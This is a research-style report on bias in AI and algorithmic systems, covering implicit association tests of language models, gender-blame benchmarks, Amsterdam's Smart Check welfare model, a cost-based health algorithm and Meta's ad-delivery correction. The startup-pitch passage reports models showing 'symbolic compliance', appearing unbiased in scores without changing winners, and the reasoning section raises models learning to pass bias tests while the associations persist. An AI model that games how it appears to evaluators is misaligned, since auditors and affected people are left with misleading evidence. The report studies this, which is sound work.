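In a second test, the models made decisions about people. In one version, the model wrote short profiles of a young married couple, Julia and Ben, and then suggested which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. GPT-4 tended to give Ben the management workshop. It also tended to recommend candidates with Black, Hispanic, Asian or Arabic names for lower-status jobs. Overall, decisions were biased for 19 stereotypes, though less strongly than word associations were. The models refused to answer about 20% of the decision questions but none of the word lists, so safety training had some effect when the question looked like a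 decision about people.

GPT-4 was also less biased when it answered "yes" or "no" about one person at a time than when it compared people. For instance, it usually agreed that a female student should study science, but when it had to divide science and the humanities between a man and a woman, it tended to give science to the man. Bai and colleagues suggest that human feedback might contribute to this difference, because it trains models on comparisons. An audit that checks applicants separately could therefore miss bias in software that ranks them against each other.

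Word associations also predicted decisions. When GPT-4's association score was one point higher, the odds of a biased decision were about 2.7 times as high. For example, if the chance of a biased decision were 50% at a score of 0, it would be 73% at a score of 1. This link is stronger than most that earlier researchers had found between bias inside a model and bias in an application. However, the decisions closely mirrored the word lists, and GPT-4 completed both tasks in the same prompt, so its word choices may have influenced the decision that followed.

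In *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026) reduced the second problem by starting each trial in a fresh session. They adapted the tests to medicine and ran them on ten models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. One task asked which of two patients, one Black and one white, was more likely to be "adherent" (to follow medical advice) and which "resistant". Stronger associations again predicted biased choices. The average association score was 0.61 for race and 0.56 for socioeconomic status. These are still forced choices about invented patients, and a doctor would rarely ask a model to label two patients this way.

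### The same model before and after safety training

Comparisons between different models cannot isolate the effect of safety training. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) compared two versions of Llama 3 70B with the same pretraining data, one with further training and one without. They asked the model directly how far it agreed that black was related to an object such as a revolver. They also tested it indirectly by asking it to match "black" and "white" with words such as "revolver" and "wallet".

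| Share of answers biased against "black" | Before further training | After further training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open questions | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Indirect questions | 64.1% | 91.4% |

An unbiased model would score close to 0% on open questions and 50% on indirect ones, where it would match the words at random. By this standard, training greatly improved the result on open questions but worsened the result on indirect ones. The formula for human feedback leaves an association unchanged if both answers earn the same reward, so it does not predict the increase on indirect questions.

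The researchers attribute this to the double meaning of "black" and "white". They copied the model's internal representation of the words into a prompt asking whether the words referred to race or colour. Further training had made a smaller version of Llama 3 represent them as colours when the context was ambiguous. If the model did not represent them as races, it might not apply what it had learned about avoiding racial bias.

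To test whether awareness of race affects bias, researchers replaced a model's internal representation with one taken from a prompt that was clearly about race. Biased answers fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. This suggests that making a model more aware of race can reduce bias. LEACE and other erasure methods take the opposite approach.

If the trained model treats "black" as a colour, linking it with revolvers may be weak evidence of how the model treats Black people, since many revolvers are black. When Sun and colleagues used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, biased answers fell to 38.5%, below the neutral 50%. The highest figures in such tests, including GPT-4's perfect score with "black" and "white", should therefore not be taken as measures of racial prejudice. This objection does not apply to results based on people's names, such as Ben and Julia, or on dialect.

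### Whether step-by-step reasoning reduces association bias

Many newer models write out intermediate steps before answering. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) repeated the word-association test with and without this reasoning. They chose fifteen stereotypes on which models had shown consistent bias in the original study and ran each test 50 times. The last two columns convert their scores into the share of words that a model matched according to the stereotype, which would be 50% for an unbiased model.

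| | Score without reasoning | Score with reasoning | Stereotyped matches without reasoning | Stereotyped matches with reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.589 | 0.181 | 79% | 59% |
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.413 | 0.130 | 71% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.519 | 0.491 | 76% | 75% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.462 | 0.461 | 73% | 73% |

The Claude result is the most informative, because the researchers switched reasoning on and off in the same model. The GPT row compares two models, GPT-4.1 without reasoning and o3 with it, so other differences between them may explain some of the drop. Llama had no built-in reasoning setting, so the researchers asked it to think step by step. Gemini had such a setting, but its score hardly changed.

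Reasoning helped most with well-known stereotypes, such as those linking race with guilt and gender with careers. It made almost no difference to associations with skin tone or body weight, where words such as "dark" and "thin" have many ordinary uses. This fits the idea that a model has to recognise a social stereotype before it can avoid it.

Apsel and Jones then tried words with no social content. "Cause" is neutral, but people often use it near words such as "damage", and they tend to use "restore" near words such as "peace". The models matched "cause" with unpleasant words and "restore" with pleasant ones, and reasoning did not reduce this. Reasoning probably lets the model apply what it learned in safety training, which covers prejudice but not the connotations of "cause". If reasoning weakened all associations learned from text, it should have weakened these too.

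Results from other models are less encouraging. Jia and colleagues compared DeepSeek's ordinary chat model with its reasoning model and found that medical associations were not significantly weaker in the reasoning model. Apsel and Jones also cite studies in which reasoning increased bias on tests of open bias. Reasoning is worth testing in a particular model, but it is not a general remedy. Even the lower scores for Claude and GPT could mean that the models have learned to handle this kind of test, while the associations still affect less recognisable tasks.

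### What extra reasoning tokens measure

Lee and Lai (2026) measured how much reasoning a model does, rather than its answers. They counted the tokens that five models used while matching groups with traits. Most of the models used more tokens for counter-stereotypical pairings than for stereotypical ones, but one did the reverse.

This resembles people's slower responses in the Implicit Association Test, and its meaning is open to the same dispute. Psychologists traditionally treated the slower responses as signs of unconscious attitudes. Apsel and Jones describe a newer view, in which people automatically learn which things occur together, whatever they believe. Someone who has seen many more female than male nurses may be quicker to connect nursing with women without thinking that men make bad nurses.

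Familiarity is an even stronger explanation in language models, because they learn by predicting the next word. A pairing could need more tokens simply because it is rare. Researchers could test this with equally rare pairings that have no social meaning, such as insects with pleasant words. If those need just as many extra tokens, the token count measures rarity rather than anything specific to prejudice.

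A token count also cannot show whether a model was working out an unusual pairing or explaining why a stereotype is unfair. A model doing the latter could use more tokens on the stereotypical pairing, which is one possible explanation for the model with the reversed result. Reading the reasoning and checking whether the final answers differ would help.

A recruiter's software can harm women by favoring male engineers, even if the preference comes from how common male engineers are in its training text rather than from hostility. The harm depends on whether the preference affects hiring decisions, which a token count does not measure.

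### Two thousand startup pitches

According to a Taiwanese news report, 何 (2026), *AI評估表面公正實則不公平 研究揭露大型語言模型潛藏偏見*, Tristan Botelho and Qingyang Wang had language models evaluate 2,000 startup pitches in an experiment at the Yale School of Management. The researchers randomly assigned each pitch a founder whose name suggested a white man, a white woman, a Black man or a Black woman.

The models gave slightly higher scores to pitches from the last three groups than to those from white men, and ranked them last less often. But the models were no more likely to choose these pitches as winners. Botelho and Wang call this "symbolic compliance", meaning that the models avoid appearing to discriminate without changing the outcome that matters.

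The two results are compatible because slightly raising a pitch's low score does not make it win. A pitch that goes from 3 to 4 out of 10 may escape last place but will still lose to one with an 8. An auditor would conclude from average scores alone that the models favoured women and Black founders, but might see no effect from looking only at winners.

The names were assigned at random, so the pitches in each group should have been equally good on average, and a fair judge would choose winners from each group at the same rate. The lack of extra winners is therefore not in itself evidence of discrimination. It would be a failure only if the models were supposed to make up for disadvantages elsewhere. If the standard is equal treatment, the higher scores are the odd result.

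A second experiment is better evidence that safety-trained models react to the appearance of bias. A model assessed pitches after seeing a human evaluator's reasons. When those reasons contained an open stereotype about the founder, the model substantially raised the scores of pitches that had been marked low. When the evaluator presented the same kind of bias as a business concern, the model made no clear adjustment. A company using such a model to check its investors' judgements would catch an investor who openly doubts women, but could miss one who always finds a commercial reason to reject them.

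### Harsher judgements of men

Some models give worse treatment to the group that stereotypes usually favour. *Harsher on Male?* (2026) presents GAMA-Bench, a set of 1,298 conflicts in which the same misconduct appears once with a man responsible and once with a woman. According to Popular AI's *AI judges men more harshly. Can you trust its relationship advice?* (2026), the study tested ten models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. These are much newer than the models in most studies of indirect bias, though they are no longer the latest.

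In conflicts between partners, the models put the full blame on men more often than on women. The gap ranged from 19 percentage points for minor violence to 26 for invasion of privacy. The models also expressed more empathy for women who had behaved badly than for men who had. In public disputes, the gap in full blame was only about six points.

In the conflicts between partners, replacing the man responsible with a woman also meant replacing the woman he had wronged with a man. The models may therefore have been harsh on men, protective of women, or both. *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* (2026) separates these possibilities by changing each person's gender independently. It uses 11,270 disputes from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong.

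| Change | Effect on the odds that the model blames the writer | Share of changed verdicts that favoured women |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writer becomes a woman | Fall by 9% to 52% | 52% to 64% |
| Other person becomes a woman | Rise to between 2.7 and 9.2 times as high | 69% to 84% |

All four models favoured women, and the other person's gender mattered more than the writer's. Most verdicts stayed the same whatever the genders. Between 2,345 and 8,590 changed, depending on the model, or roughly 5% to 19% of the comparisons if each dispute provided four.

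The two studies do not establish that training models to avoid sexism against women made them unfair to men, because neither compares the same model before and after safety training. The "women-are-wonderful" effect is named after a finding that people tend to attribute more good qualities to women than to men, so the models could have learned it from ordinary text. Safety training might have strengthened the effect, left it unchanged or weakened it.

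The size of the effect is also uncertain. In GAMA-Bench, AI models helped write the scenarios, and Gemini 3 Pro was the main judge of the answers. Popular AI mentions another 2026 study of relationship conflicts, in which models rated men only 0.16 points more at fault than women on a 0-to-7 scale. In a separate study of moral judgements, three of the ten models showed no variation in the relevant tests.

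A model can be biased against women in one task and against men in another. The same chat model could suggest Ben over Julia for a management workshop and blame him for most of a quarrel with her. If an auditor averaged the two results into a single gender-bias score, the biases could cancel out and the model would look fair.

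## Observations of deployed systems

Most tests of reweighting and balancing use benchmarks or past records, but the city of Amsterdam reweighted a model's training data and then used the model on people applying for welfare.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass it to investigators, who may demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit their home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to take over the caseworker's first screening. Officials wanted it to flag fewer people and be right more often. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the aim was to keep people out of debt, since anyone who is overpaid has to repay the excess.

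Amsterdam let journalists examine Smart Check, its model for detecting welfare fraud. Privacy law barred the city from sharing applicants' records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and gave them the totals. Smart Check calculated a risk score from 15 features and flagged every application that scored above 0.56, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) lists previous benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file among the features. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes.

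The labels came from 3,400 past investigations. More than half of these cases had the label "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. The city admitted that the label was open to subjective interpretation.

### The first model under four metrics

Lighthouse Reports calculated four metrics for the original model:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
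| --- | --- | --- |
| Share flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| Wrongly flagged people as a share of the whole group | 13.70% | 17.68% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on three metrics, and Dutch applicants fared worse on the false discovery rate. The city chose to equalise the metric that Lighthouse Reports calls the false positive share. Officials reasoned that needless investigations are a burden that every group should bear equally. They thought the false discovery rate focused too much on efficiency and too little on harm to vulnerable groups.

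The false positive share depends partly on how many people in a group have done nothing wrong:

false positive share = false positive rate × (1 − base rate)

The figures in the table imply base rates of about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch applicants in this sample. If the city had brought false positives to 14% of all applicants in each group, the model would still have flagged about 35% of non-Dutch applicants with nothing wrong in their applications, compared with 26% of such Dutch applicants.

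The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, with no consequences for the applicants. Non-Dutch people were about 30% more likely than Dutch people to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Men were 14% more likely than women to be wrongly flagged. The city also checked its caseworkers, which few organisations do before introducing a model, and found that they instead wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

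### Reweighting and the live pilot

To correct Smart Check, the city reweighted the training data by nationality. Among investigation-worthy cases, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western nationality. It did the reverse among the other cases. Kamiran and Calders's formula produces the same pattern when one group has a higher base rate. In testing, the false positive shares of the two groups became almost equal. The weights probably worked because the model, unlike large networks, was too simple to memorise its training data.

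Two side effects appeared before the pilot. The gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew, as did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and people without children. The first model had already wrongly flagged parents more often. A city spokesperson later said that the bias analysis had not considered whether applicants had children.

Smart Check had no nationality column, so the weights could lower the scores of non-Western applicants only by changing how much features such as assets and addresses mattered. These changes may have raised the scores of parents with similar features. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) found in simulations that reweighting can shift errors onto smaller groups in which the outcome is more common, but the simulations do not show whether this happened in Amsterdam. The impossibility theorems do not imply that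 helping one group always harms another, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far in calling such trade-offs unavoidable.

Before the pilot, the city was optimistic about the model. Its entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, states that the model treated groups more equally than caseworkers did on almost all sensitive characteristics and was better at selecting applications to investigate.

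From June to August 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through Smart Check, this time with real consequences. The model led to more investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely than non-Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged. The city ended the project in November 2023.

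### Why the pilot differed from the tests

The extra investigations probably happened because the threshold was too low. The model was trained on data in which more than half of the cases merited investigation, so it gave high scores too readily to ordinary applicants. Lighthouse Reports says that the city could easily have raised the threshold, but the reversed bias is harder to explain.

The change of population may have contributed, because Smart Check learned from people the city had already chosen to investigate but scored everyone who applied during the pilot. Kallus and Zhou found, using data on police stops, that equalising errors in a selected group may not equalise them in the wider population. However, a change in base rates alone would have had the opposite effect to the one seen in the pilot. Suppose the corrected model had false positive shares of 14% in the earlier sample,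 and so false positive rates of 26% for Dutch and 35% for non-Dutch applicants. At the same rates, in a population where almost everyone was honest, a larger share of non-Dutch applicants would have been wrongly flagged. For the gap to reverse, the false positive rates themselves must have changed, perhaps because honest applicants in general differed from the honest people the city had investigated before.

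The results for women also suggest that the weights were not the only cause. The city corrected only for nationality. In testing, this left the bias against men unchanged, and bias against women appeared only in the pilot.

Noisy labels are another possible explanation. Women and Dutch nationals, the groups that fared worse in the pilot, were also the groups caseworkers had wrongly flagged more often. This may be a coincidence, but in both cases city employees decided whether a flag was justified. If they were quicker to find fault with men and foreign nationals, flags on women and Dutch nationals would look mistaken more often, whether they came from the pilot or from caseworkers.

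Chance could also have contributed. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women, or 22% more women than men. A gap at least that large would occur about one time in six even if the model treated men and women alike. If the model wrongly flagged twice as many people of each sex, the same percentage difference would be much less likely to arise by chance.

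### What the city and its critics concluded

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model, but accepted that the city could not rule out that it was discriminating. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project because he would have found such a biased algorithm very hard to justify. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. It had hoped to save €2.4 million a year.

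The Participation Council, which includes welfare recipients and their advocates, persuaded the city to use fewer features and leave out age, but in March 2022 it called for an end to the experiment. It argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Before the pilot, the digital rights advocate Hans de Zwart warned that reweighting by migration background might leave migrant women, or those in certain postcodes, worse off. He would prefer an algorithm that finds people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied.

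Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, points out that ending the project meant going back to caseworkers whose decisions were also biased. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asks why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias Amsterdam had not systematically tried to correct. The city has promised a report on that bias but has postponed it several times.

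Berkers and Chen have a good argument against judging the model by a standard that caseworkers could not meet. But their argument does not address the Participation Council's objection to the scale of the screening, which would apply even to an unbiased model. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime council member, agrees that the existing process discriminates.

### A health algorithm that predicted cost

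Amsterdam changed how much each label counted, but in one American healthcare algorithm the label itself was the problem. Hospitals and insurers use commercial algorithms to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one that predicted how much a patient's care would cost. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

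Balancing the data would not have solved the problem. Suppose a collection contains 1,000 Black and 1,000 white patients who are equally ill, and hospitals spent an average of $7,000 per Black patient and $10,000 per white patient. Even if every bill is accurate, a model that predicts the bills perfectly will rank white patients higher on average. Joint balancing could equalise the share of each group labelled "high cost", but it would do so by giving more weight to Black patients with high bills, who may be the ones with the best access to care rather than the sickest.

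Changing what the algorithm predicted worked much better. Obermeyer and colleagues reduced the bias by 84% when they had the algorithm predict more than future cost, according to the Star Tribune article *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*. By the standard used here, patients with the same score should be equally ill.

After the research appeared, New York officials wrote to UnitedHealth Group, telling it to show that the algorithm, Impact Pro, did not discriminate or to stop using it, according to Fox 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cautions that the findings come from one algorithm at one academic medical centre. Obermeyer and colleagues nevertheless considered the approach typical of the health sector, and any algorithm that uses spending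 as a measure of need risks the same mistake where access to care is unequal.

An audit that compared predicted with actual costs would have missed the fault. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* notes that the cost predictions were equally good for Black and white patients. It presents a method for using a small sample to compare possible labels, such as total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions. The sample had 1,024 patients and was balanced by race, so the differences between the labels did not come from unequal group sizes.

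Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) found in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* that adding features to a model trained on arrests can make it worse at predicting crime. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed area. That person is more likely to be arrested again, but has probably committed fewer crimes, because it takes fewer offences to build up the same arrest record there. If the area itself has little effect on crime, adding it to the model improves predictions of arrest but worsens predictions of crime.

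They prove that developers should leave a feature out of a model in which it has a linear effect if, after accounting for the other features, its correlations with the recorded outcome and the true outcome have opposite signs. In healthcare, good insurance might be such a feature. Of two patients with the same past bills, the better-insured one may cost more next year but be less ill. Developers can check the correlation with cost in their data, but checking the correlation with illness requires a separate measure of illness.

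### Meta's correction for adverts

Meta uses a different remedy, which corrects a system's results while the system is running. Advertisers on Facebook choose who may see an advert, but Meta's software selects which of those people see it, partly by predicting who will respond. In 2022 the US government sued Meta, alleging that this process discriminated in housing adverts. According to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms*, Meta settled the case by paying a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum, and agreeing to build the remedy, called the Variance Reduction System. Meta later voluntarily extended it to job and credit adverts.

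The system checks who has seen an advert so far and compares them with the eligible audience, meaning the active users whom the advertiser has targeted. If one group has received too few views, the system adjusts Meta's bids in the auctions that decide which advert each user sees. The measure of bias is:

variance = ½ × Σ |group's share of the eligible audience's views − group's share of this advert's views|

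Variance compares a group's share of all advert views over the past 30 days with its share of a particular advert's views. With two groups, if one accounts for half of all views but only 40% of an advert's views, the variance is 10%. The settlement requires a racial variance of 10% or less for 81% of housing adverts with at least 1,000 views. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes the goal as statistical parity between the targeted and actual audiences. The system does not use race or gender directly when it bids, but if it succeeds, it has the same effect as using them would.

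Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested Meta's correction from outside the company. They ran adverts for products such as hair care, golf and university courses, each once with the correction and once without. They switched the correction on by labelling an advert as housing. Six adverts, two group attributes and three audiences gave 36 pairs.

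Racial variance was above 10% in all 18 tests without the correction and below 10% in all 18 with it, including 15 where it was below 5%. Gender variance needed less correction because it was already below 5% in 15 of 18 tests. The correction seemed much weaker for the adverts that Meta had included voluntarily. The table shows who saw the hair-care advert under different labels. Black users' estimated share of the eligible audience's views was 42%.

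| Label on the advert | Share shown to Black users |
| --- | --- |
| None | 60–65% |
| Housing | 43–44% |
| Job or credit | 55–60% |

Advertisers bore much of the cost of the correction, which raised the price of reaching 1,000 people by an average of 12.02%. Users also lost out, because each advert reached 9.82% fewer people for the same budget. In four of six tests with the hair-care advert, the correction made the groups more equal partly by reducing the number of people in both groups who saw it.

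The settlement counts views rather than people, so an advert shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly balanced if the target were half and half. Meta could also comply while leaving its largest adverts uncorrected. In a sample of political adverts, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all views. Imana and colleagues claim only that the rules permit this, not that Meta chooses adverts in this way.

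The measured drop in variance may be somewhat too large. Imana and colleagues could not see Meta's figures for the eligible audience, so they estimated them from the average results with the correction switched on. The results for corrected adverts were therefore likely to be close to the estimate. The findings on cost and reach do not depend on this estimate, though they come from adverts with budgets of only $20. Paired adverts also had to go to separate audiences to avoid competing with each other.

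Imana and colleagues tested a simpler method than Meta's correction. They split each $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. In most of the tests, this reached more people in every group than Meta's correction did, at a lower cost per person, so evening out the audience does not have to cost more. But American platforms do not let advertisers target housing, job or credit adverts by race or gender, so Meta would have to split the budgets itself.

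Corpus and Koenecke (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, tested budget-splitting in a state agency's real Google campaign advertising help for small businesses. Google had been showing the adverts to more men than women. Google also lists some users' gender as "unknown", and campaigns aimed only at men and women would miss them, so the design included these users too. Splitting the budget reduced the gender gap and cost less than more detailed targeting, but did not even out the audience as much. It also depended on Google's guesses about gender, which may be wrong.

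The Justice Department said court oversight of Meta's system was due to last until 27 June 2026. An outside reviewer checked Meta's compliance during that time, but Meta paid for the reviews and supplied the data. The reviewer received no information about costs, so its reports could not have shown who was paying for the correction.

### What field data and experiments can each reveal

Field data can reveal problems in parts of a process that a model test leaves out. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) reports an audit of Barcelona's public employment agency, where staff search a commercial database and draw up shortlists for employers. Across about 497,000 records from 2017 to 2022, men and women had similar results overall, but for jobs with mid-range salaries, women made the shortlist at 79% of the men's rate. People aged 55 and over were missing from the data entirely, although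 they made up 15.6% of the city's workforce. A fairness metric calculated only for the people in the database could not have detected this.

The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates narrowed from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, so auditors could have reached a different conclusion in 2017 than in 2022. Laboratory tests usually keep the population fixed, so they cannot show how a system's fairness will change as applicants, staff and the job market change.

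But Galdón-Clavell could not determine how much of the gap came from the software, from the staff who chose the search terms or from differences between candidates. The agency's data did not include qualifications, and nobody had recorded which people the searches left out. Amsterdam also cannot separate the possible causes of its results. Both the applicants and the consequences of being flagged changed between the tests and the pilot, and the city cannot rerun the summer 2023 pilot with only one of those changes.

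Experiments can isolate causes because researchers control the data. Schrouff and colleagues, for example, could add a second hidden factor to their images and measure the effect of balancing with and without it. Their results show how balancing can go wrong, but not how often it does in a welfare office or a hospital.

Imana and colleagues combined the two approaches by running a controlled comparison on a live system. A city testing a welfare model could do something similar by randomly assigning applications to the model or to caseworkers. It would also have to investigate a random sample of people neither had flagged, to find out what each had missed. This would produce much better evidence but put more honest applicants through the investigations that Amsterdam was trying to spare them.
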